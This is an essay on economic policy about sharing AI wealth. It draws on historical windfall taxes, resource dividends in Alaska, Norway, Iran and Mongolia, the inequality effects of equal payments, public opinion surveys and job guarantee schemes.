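In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied two centuries of taxation in 20 countries to find out when governments taxed the rich heavily. Neither high inequality nor giving poorer people the vote reliably led to heavy taxes on the rich. The largest increases came with the mass wars of the twentieth century. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and Britain was taxing excess wartime profits at 80% by 1917. Countries that fought with mass armies raised their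 top rates much more than countries that stayed out.

Scheve and Stasavage explain this with the compensatory argument. People support heavy taxes on the rich when they think the state has favoured the rich, because the tax restores equal treatment. In the First World War, governments conscripted young men, most of whom had little property, while factory owners stayed at home and earned more from war contracts. Supporters of higher taxes called for the conscription of wealth as well.

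War also made governments desperate for money, but that does not explain why they turned to the rich when they could have relied more on borrowing or on taxes that everyone paid. A more serious objection to the fairness explanation is that governments needed soldiers and munitions workers, who could demand something in return. People may have argued for the taxes on grounds of fairness and had the bargaining power to get them because of the war. Workers replaced by AI could have a strong fairness argument but little bargaining power.

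By this account, a politician who wants heavy taxes on AI should explain how the state helped the owners of AI companies. Many American states, for example, have exempted data centres from sales taxes, and governments have financed much of the research behind AI. The complaint about training data is mainly about what companies did, but it becomes a complaint about the state if lawmakers excuse the companies from paying for the data. Pointing out that the owners are very rich would probably be less persuasive, as it was in the historical cases.

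### Britain's windfall tax of 1997

Britain offers a peacetime example. Conservative governments sold the telephone, gas, water and electricity companies between 1984 and the mid-1990s, and the companies' profits, share prices and executive pay rose quickly. In 1995, after British Gas's chief executive, Cedric Brown, had received a 75% raise, protesters brought a pig named Cedric to the company's annual meeting. Labour promised a one-off tax on the privatized companies' excess profits and won the 1997 election by a landslide.

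The new government argued that the state had sold the companies too cheaply and then regulated them too lightly, which is a compensatory argument. It calculated the tax as

tax = 0.23 × (9 × P − F),

where P is a company's average annual profit over up to four years after its sale, and F is the price for which the government sold it. Nine was a cautious estimate of how many years' profit the company had been worth. A company that the government sold for £1 billion and that then earned £200 million a year should have sold for £1.8 billion by this formula, so it owed 23% of the missing £800 million, or £184 million. In all, the tax raised about £5.2 billion, most of it for programmes to help unemployed people into work.

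The 1997 tax fell on past profits, which companies could no longer change, so it gave them little reason to invest less as long as their owners believed it would not be repeated. This is an advantage over Sanders's tax on future shares. But promises not to repeat or extend a tax are hard to believe. In 2022, a Conservative government introduced a levy on oil and gas profits that was due to end in 2025, and later governments raised the rate and extended it to 2030.

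The 1997 tax often missed the people who had made the windfall. Someone who bought shares at £1 and sold them at £1.80 before the election paid nothing, while the pension fund that bought them bore the cost. If Congress waited until AI companies had gone public and many founders and early backers had sold their shares, a tax aimed at a few billionaires would likewise reach millions of people's retirement savings.

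The tax is good evidence that a compensatory argument can win support without a war when people can see the favour, but weaker evidence that paying makes a fortune legitimate. In a 2017 survey for the Legatum Institute, a British think tank, 83% of people favoured public ownership of water companies. The companies had since taken on large debts and paid generous dividends, so people may have been objecting to this new conduct rather than the original sale. Even so, one payment had not secured lasting public acceptance of private ownership.

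### A state that owns what it regulates

A public stake gives the government a financial reason to go easy on AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that the government would profit from helping the company grow. A government with a stake in OpenAI would also lose money by delaying one of OpenAI's models.

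The conflict of interest grows with the size of the public stake. If a new safety rule reduced the value of the whole industry by 10%, Sanders's $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and the annual payment would fall by about $100 a person. Voters might then oppose a rule they would otherwise have wanted. Under the bill, the government's board members could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit. That would ease the conflict inside the companies, but Congress would still face pressure from voters who wanted larger payments.

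Tom's Hardware noted that reports of OpenAI's 5% offer came days after Washington had delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. Altman had first raised the idea with Trump in early 2025, so the delay cannot have inspired it. But a company waiting for permission to release a product would have an obvious motive to make such an offer, and onlookers cannot tell whether it is being generous or trying to win approval.

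Sanders's plan could also reduce competition between AI companies. American law prohibits the same person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that putting government representatives with the same goals on every AI company's board could lead rivals to coordinate. The bill forbids such coordination, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. Safety advocates might welcome some coordination, for instance if it slowed a race to release dangerous models.

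A fund that invests widely reduces these conflicts. Norway's oil fund buys only foreign assets, so it owns no shares in the Norwegian companies its government regulates. OpenAI's plan for diversified investments would have some of the same benefit, but the public would get less of the gain if a few AI companies took most of the world's profits.

### Claims, favours and a public voice

Sanders's bill is the only one of the four 2026 proposals that openly rests on a claim about where AI wealth came from. If people believe the claim, they would see payments from the fund as their own money rather than charity, and the Ghanaian and Ugandan experiments suggest they would watch it closely. The bill's payments only roughly match the claim. A novelist whose books trained the models would receive the same as someone who had written nothing, and a Kenyan journalist would receive nothing. The bill's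 figure of half is also a round number, not an estimate of what the training data contributed.

By contrast, a company that donates a stake implies that the shares are its own and that the public should be grateful for them. Frye's Russian respondents gave owners credit for good works, so donations could still help. They would help less if people thought the company was donating in exchange for lenient regulation, because the American experiments on corrupt executives suggest that dishonesty hurts owners' public standing more than luck does.

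Amodei's taxes would avoid that suspicion if the same rate applied to everyone. A higher capital gains tax would treat an AI founder and a property investor alike, so nobody would need to decide whose gains were stolen. But it would not satisfy people who think AI fortunes are a special case. The British windfall tax combined a published formula with a claim about the origin of the gains, but it looked less like a general rule because it applied to a short list of companies whose profits were already known.

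None of the plans gives citizens much direct control. Under Sanders's bill, citizens would elect the politicians, who would choose the commissioners, who would choose the board members. The Swedish experiments suggest that people's acceptance may depend less on direct control than on whether they like what the commission does. Individual accounts would give people their own shares, which a later government would find harder to take back than shares in a federal fund. But someone with a few hundred dollars of AI shares would have no more influence over the company than any other small investor, and whoever managed the accounts would probably cast the votes.

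## Dividends, basic income, public services and guaranteed work

A government that collects AI wealth, as shares or taxes, has to decide how to distribute it. It can send everyone cash, spend the money on services such as health care, or pay people to work. Several governments have tried to share income from oil and minerals, with very different results.

| Place | What people got | What protected it | What happened |
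|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Yearly cash since 1982 | A state law | The state still pays, but has abandoned the formula |
| Norway | Public services | An agreement between political parties | The agreement has lasted since 2001 |
| Iran | Monthly cash from 2010 | A law, with the amount fixed in rials | Inflation destroyed most of its value |
| Mongolia | Monthly cash from 2010 | Election promises | The payments ended in 2012 |

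### Alaska's dividend

In 1976, Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and lease income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. They wanted to save for the future and to stop politicians from wasting the oil money, according to the state supreme court's opinion in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017). The state may spend what the fund earns, but it would need another amendment to spend the principal.

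Alaska's first dividend plan rewarded long residence. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*, a 1980 law would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. Someone who had lived there since statehood would have received about $1,050, and someone who had lived there for one year would have received $50. The US Supreme Court struck down the law in 1982 for treating residents unequally, so the legislature paid everyone the same amount, starting with $1,000 each.

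The law sets the dividend as

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (the fund's net income over five years) / (number of recipients).

Since 21% of five years' income is roughly one average year's income, a single bad year for investments does not wipe out the payment. If the fund earned $13 billion over five years and 640,000 people qualified, each would get about $2,130.

Alaskans expected about that much in 2016. But oil prices had fallen by more than half since 2014, and the state had no income or sales tax, as BIEN, a network that studies basic income, points out. Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of the dividend money, and each person received $1,022. Three current and former legislators sued and lost. The court concluded that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs" (Anchorage Daily News, 2017).

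Alaska's constitution has kept the fund's principal safe, but one governor was able to halve the dividend with a veto, despite public support for it. In 1999, the state had asked voters whether to use some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, and about 83% voted no, according to Must Read Alaska's *What voters advised lawmakers in 1999 when asked about using Permanent Fund*. The plan, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*, would have set the dividend at a minimum of $1,700 for two years and about $1,340 after that, growing with the fund. Deseret News reported that oil companies paid for a third of the campaign in favour, and that conservatives, environmentalists and advocates for the poor joined forces to oppose the plan.

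Those voters may not have gained by defending the formula. It paid only $846 in 2005, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. However, weak investment returns might have reduced the $1,340 too.

Walker's veto produced a backlash. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising full dividends, but the legislature never went back to paying them. In 2025 the state paid $1,000, the lowest amount ever after adjusting for inflation, yet Alaska Public Media (2025) reported that the dividend was not a contentious issue for that year's budget negotiators. Alaskans may have got used to smaller payments, just as people get used to prices and wages they once thought unfair. The dividend had ranged from $331 to $3,284, so they had no steady amount to compare the smaller payments with.

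The dividend now competes with public services for state money. Sabbatini reports in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* that the formula would have paid each recipient about $3,650 in 2026, at a cost of $2.4 billion. Legislators settled on $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, and gave education another $144 million. News From The States (2026) reports that the Republican minority in the state House wanted the formula dividend, while the multiparty majority coalition preferred to spend more on services.

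Cutting everyone's payment by the same amount hurts poor people most. A cut of $1,000 per person costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10% of a $40,000 income but 1% of a $400,000 income. Fortune (2025) describes some Alaskans spending the dividend on holidays and others relying on it for food and fuel.

Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*, reports that Walker proposed in 2026 to end the dividend with a last payment of $10,000. That equals ten years of dividends at the 2025 level, but less than three years under the formula. Alaskans elected Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins governor instead, and he plans to amend the constitution's rules for the fund. Keithley (2026), in *The fiscal amendment*, argues that the amendment should also protect the dividend, because otherwise it would secure the government's income but not families'.

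### Norway's services

Norway's government puts its oil and gas income into a fund worth about $2 trillion and spends a small part of the fund each year through the ordinary budget, rather than sending people cheques. Under a rule that most parties accepted in 2001, the government should spend, on average, no more than the fund is likely to earn after inflation. Governments estimated this return at 4% a year until 2017, when they lowered the estimate to 3%. At that rate, a $2 trillion fund provides $60 billion a year, or about $10,700 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The money covers roughly a quarter of the national budget.

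Norway's spending rule is a political agreement that parliament could drop at any time, so it is legally weaker than Alaska's dividend law. It has lasted longer partly because the main parties all accepted it. The Progress Party had campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money, but kept to the rule after it joined the government in 2013. The rule also lets governments spend more in a recession, so they can respond to a crisis without breaking it. And it has been fairly easy to obey because the fund grew so quickly that 3% of it kept growing too. It would be harder to obey if share prices fell for a long time.

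Norwegians also kept paying high taxes, which gave them more reason to watch the budget than citizens of most oil states have. They trust their government more than people in most countries do. A country with corrupt hospitals and schools would gain much less by copying Norway.

Paying for public services has a political drawback, because patients cannot tell which part of a hip operation the oil fund paid for. An AI fund that worked the same way could make people better off without improving their opinion of AI fortunes. People notice a dividend that arrives every October much more easily, but they also notice when it shrinks.

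### Iran's fuel money

Iran's payments compensated people for the loss of subsidies. The government had long sold fuel and bread far below market prices, which helped rich families with several cars more than poor ones with none. In December 2010, it raised these prices sharply, some to several times their previous level, and began paying 455,000 rials (then about $45) a month for each person in nearly every household. The payments added more than a quarter to a typical household's income. The government deposited the first payments before prices rose, but people could withdraw them only once the increase took effect.

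The earlier price rise caused little unrest. In November 2019, Iran's government raised petrol prices again, by at least 50%, in the middle of the night and without warning. It promised to give the proceeds to 60 million people but had not yet paid them when protests broke out across the country. Security forces killed hundreds of people.

These two cases suggest that people accept a loss more readily when the compensation arrives first. But American sanctions had made Iranians much poorer by 2019, and in 2010 the government had only recently crushed a mass protest movement. Hardship in 2019 and fear in 2010 could explain much of the difference.

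The cash payment itself lost its value without any public decision to cut it. It stayed at 455,000 rials for more than ten years while inflation averaged over 20% a year. At exactly 20%, a fixed payment loses half its value in about four years, and after ten years it is worth

1 / 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.16,

or 16% of what it was. The scheme also added to inflation, because the payments cost more than the higher prices brought in and the government borrowed from the central bank to cover the gap. By late 2022, the original payment was worth little more than a dollar a month at the market exchange rate, and the government had introduced new, larger ones when it removed a subsidy on imported food.

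### Mongolia's election promises

Before Mongolia's 2008 election, the Democratic Party promised every citizen 1 million tögrög (about $860) from the country's new mines. The ruling party then promised 1.5 million. Neither party had the money, since the largest copper mine had not yet started producing.

The two parties then governed together, and from 2010 they paid out much smaller sums, which soon became 21,000 tögrög a month. At that rate, keeping the larger promise would have taken six years. The payments still cost about 5% of the country's annual output, and the government funded much of this with advances from mining companies and loans against future coal sales. It ended the universal payments around the next election, in 2012, and went back to payments for children only. Citizens had also received shares in a state coal company, but the shares paid no regular income for years.

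Alaska paid dividends out of investment income it had already earned, whereas Mongolia's parties competed to promise payments from income they hoped for. Politicians could easily make the same kind of promises as Mongolia's parties about AI income. A party that promised $1,000 a year from future AI profits would encourage its rival to promise $1,500. If the profits came late or went to another country, the winner would have to borrow or pay less than it had promised.

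### What an equal payment does to inequality

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions. According to the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), Alaska's dividend is the closest programme to one. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) notes that no country has adopted a basic income permanently, and that experiments have generally found little reduction in work.

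Growiec and colleagues model an economy in which people receive income from wages, capital and AI services, pay tax on each, and get an equal payment, T. They show that the payment alone does not affect the variance of incomes, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

variance of (income + T) = variance of income.

Giving everyone the same amount does not change the gaps between people, but how the government raises the money can.

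Suppose a country has three people: a cleaner who earns 20, an engineer who earns 40, and an owner who receives 120 in profits. The table shows what happens if the government gives each of them 10.

| Where the money comes from | Cleaner | Engineer | Owner | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 20 | 40 | 120 | 1,867 |
| Income from abroad | 30 | 50 | 130 | 1,867 |
| A 25% tax on profits | 30 | 50 | 100 | 867 |
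| A 50% tax on wages | 20 | 30 | 130 | 2,467 |

Suppose a tax on wages funds a basic income of 10 for each of three people. A cleaner pays 10 in tax and gets 10 back, an engineer pays 20 and gets 10 back, and a business owner with no wages pays nothing and gets 10. A basic income could therefore increase inequality if a country kept taxing mainly wages.

The income from abroad does reduce inequality by other measures. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.37 to 0.32 in this example, because the same gaps are smaller relative to the average income. The payment also raises the cleaner's income by half, and she may care more about that than about the variance.

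Growiec and colleagues expect that if machines did all essential work, nearly all income would go to the owners of physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots. If the government taxed capital income at a rate τ and shared the proceeds equally, the variance of after-tax incomes would be proportional to (1 − τ)². A 50% tax would therefore cut the variance to a quarter of what it would be with no tax. A tax on AI software, such as a token tax, would eventually do little, because hardware would be scarcer than software and would earn most of the income.

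The payment would also have to grow with capital income. Otherwise it would become too small to matter in a fast-growing economy, even without inflation like Iran's. Capital owners would have good reason to lobby for slower increases. Universal basic capital avoids this problem by giving everyone a stake in capital, which grows with the economy. Growiec and colleagues add that people should not be able to sell their stakes, which is sensible given what happened to Russia's vouchers.

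### What people say they want

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a 2026 survey, run with the Windfall Trust, of 1,041 people in 64 countries. The respondents came from an online panel, and 67% were under 35, so they do not represent the world's population.

If AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents would want free public services for their community, and only 10% would want cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people, and only 9% chose government grants or better public services.

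The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to provide them. Some 56% of respondents distrusted their government to do what is right, compared with 27% who trusted it. Corruption was the most common worry about an AI fund, at 48.7%, followed by government interference at 32.2%. Cash has an advantage for people with these worries, because someone who expects $50 knows at once if it does not arrive, while patients cannot easily tell whether an official has stolen a tenth of their clinic's budget.

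The two questions also differed in scale. The first was about a community and the second about a global fund, which would struggle to run a village clinic even if every government were honest. Distrust probably explains part of the contrast, but the survey cannot show how much.

Americans seem to favour cash more when a question names AI companies as the source. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* describes a 2026 poll in which 75% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit. Almost every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, but the youngest adults preferred public ownership stakes, share transfers, and spending on retraining and AI safety.

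The public and corporate leaders have different priorities for how companies should use profits from AI. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that April, 63% named investment in the workforce among their top three uses for these profits, and 57% named lower prices, according to Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026). Corporate leaders' top priorities were research and returns to shareholders. Among the public, 58% thought companies should spend more than 5% of their AI investment, excluding infrastructure, on helping displaced workers, compared with 17% of corporate leaders.

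The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which develops policies for spreading AI's gains, has tested the widest range of options. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) ranks 79 policies by net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. Respondents read short arguments for and against each policy and then had to choose a side. Sixty-one policies had more supporters than opponents, and the top twelve each had net support of at least 40 points (at least 70% in favour). Policies on jobs and training were clearly more popular than those on taxes, income support or ownership.

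Survey respondents can approve of a policy without having to give anything up, so a high ranking does not mean they would accept a trade-off to get it. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that Americans broadly agree that AI's benefits should be shared but rank this as a low priority. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 39.9% picked an AI tax to fund a dividend and 37.3% picked free retraining, a gap too small to say which was more popular. CSAIP acknowledges that the most popular policies may be too small for the disruption AI could cause.

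### A right or a gift

The Collective Intelligence Project also asked why AI's benefits should be shared. The most common answer, at 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge. Compensation for lost jobs was chosen by 32%, and payment for personal data that companies had used without consent by 13%. Compensation for lost jobs was the top answer in the Middle East and North Africa, at 50%, and narrowly in Europe.

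Some politicians combine these reasons. Alex Bores, who proposed an AI dividend while running for Congress, said in a statement quoted by Semafor that AI wealth is "built off our data, our ideas, our work". He also called the dividend an insurance policy. The two arguments lead to different payments. Insurance pays only people who suffer a loss, and a government could fairly stop paying them when they find work. If people own part of the wealth, they should be paid whether or not AI has harmed them.

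Thomas Paine made the ownership argument about land in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He thought the earth had belonged to everyone before some people fenced it off, so landowners owed the community a rent. They could keep the value they had added by farming it. Paine wanted a national fund to pay everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from 50, and insisted that this was "not charity but a right".

Shared knowledge, unlike land that a farmer has fenced, is still available to everyone else after a company trains a model on it. Nearly every invention also draws on shared knowledge, so the same argument for a public share could apply to a surgeon's income or a novelist's. Supporters can reply that AI draws on far more of this knowledge and may take away the livelihoods of the people who produced it. Even then, as with Sanders's bill, the argument does not settle how large the public's share should be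 or which countries should receive it.

When money was short, 55% of respondents preferred to give more to fewer people in genuine need, and 64% would start in the poorest regions even if AI had not caused the poverty. This differs from a simple inheritance, where the richest of three siblings who inherit a house still gets a third. Respondents seem to think that shared knowledge justifies collecting the money, but that need should determine who gets it.

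A payment based on need can do more for the poor. Giving $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion, which could instead give $5,000 to each person in the poorest fifth. But the other four fifths would receive nothing and have less reason to defend the programme. Recipients may also feel that they are receiving charity. In an experiment published in 2020, researchers gave small cash payments to 565 low-income people in Nairobi. Those who heard that the money was to help them reach their goals or support their community were more likely to choose a business-training video than those who heard that it was to relieve poverty. The researchers did not test the effect of telling people that they had a right to the money.

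Many Alaskans believed the oil money was theirs, but the state supreme court still ruled that their dividend depended on the yearly budget. Believing they have a right to a payment helps people defend it at elections but doesn't guarantee it. A constitutional rule is much harder for a government to set aside in a bad year.

### Retraining and guaranteed work

In the global survey, 52% of respondents preferred a society with guaranteed jobs, while 39% preferred one with a guaranteed income. Those who preferred jobs talked mostly about identity, purpose and social contact. However, the guaranteed jobs came with shorter hours and better conditions, which may have been why some people chose them. Only 26.6% said their present job met their own definition of a good one.

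In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reports a similar preference among 12,000 Americans, though committed Democratic voters leaned towards a basic income. A plurality also thought every citizen should own an equal share of robots and AI systems. Blue Rose Research (2026), which ran the survey, concludes elsewhere that voters want the government to protect people and keep the economy fair, not to hand out checks. That fits the spectator experiments, in which participants thought people deserved an income more if they had worked for it.

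Retraining is the most familiar way to help people back into work, but its record is mixed. The main American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, Trade Adjustment Assistance, did poorly in a federal evaluation published in 2012. A later study by the economist Benjamin Hyman found that it raised workers' total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. Even good training does little if AI has reduced the number of jobs, or if AI can do the new job before the trainee has learned it.

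A job guarantee doesn't depend on private employers having vacancies. In *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era*, Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California in 2026, promised a well-paid job to every worker affected by AI. A token tax on companies' use of AI would pay for it. If Growiec and colleagues are right, that tax would become less useful as automation became more complete and more people needed the jobs.

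Even a legal guarantee of work depends on money and administration. A 2005 Indian law promised rural households up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. In 2009–10, about 45% of rural households wanted the work and only about 25% got any, with the largest shortfalls in some of the poorest states. A smaller trial in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl had better results. From 2020, it offered a job to everyone who had been unemployed for more than a year, and researchers found that participants were better off financially, happier and less isolated. But few people in the town qualified, and machines could not yet do most of their work.

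Suppose a machine can do a task for $5 an hour and the government pays a person $20 an hour to do it. The person's work saves the $5 the machine would have cost, and the other $15 is in effect a basic income that people must show up to receive. If the worker and the taxpayers know this, the job may not give the worker the sense of purpose that made guaranteed work attractive. It might be kinder to send people the $15 and let them spend the day as they like.

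Some work could keep its value because people want a human to do it, such as looking after children or keeping old people company. A job guarantee limited to this kind of work would be easier to defend, but not everyone is good at it, and people don't want a carer who was assigned to them only because there was no other work. Shorter working weeks could spread the remaining jobs among more people, but workers whose hours were cut would earn less at the same hourly wage unless a dividend made up the difference.

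Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes two programmes that could run side by side, since nobody knows how many jobs AI will take. One would give displaced workers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference if their next job pays less. The other would be a small universal dividend, funded by a tax on the digital sector, which the government could increase if jobs stayed scarce. The government would then have a working payment system before most people needed it, as Iran did before it raised fuel prices in 2010. But it would still have to choose to increase the dividend, perhaps when workers had lost most of their bargaining power.
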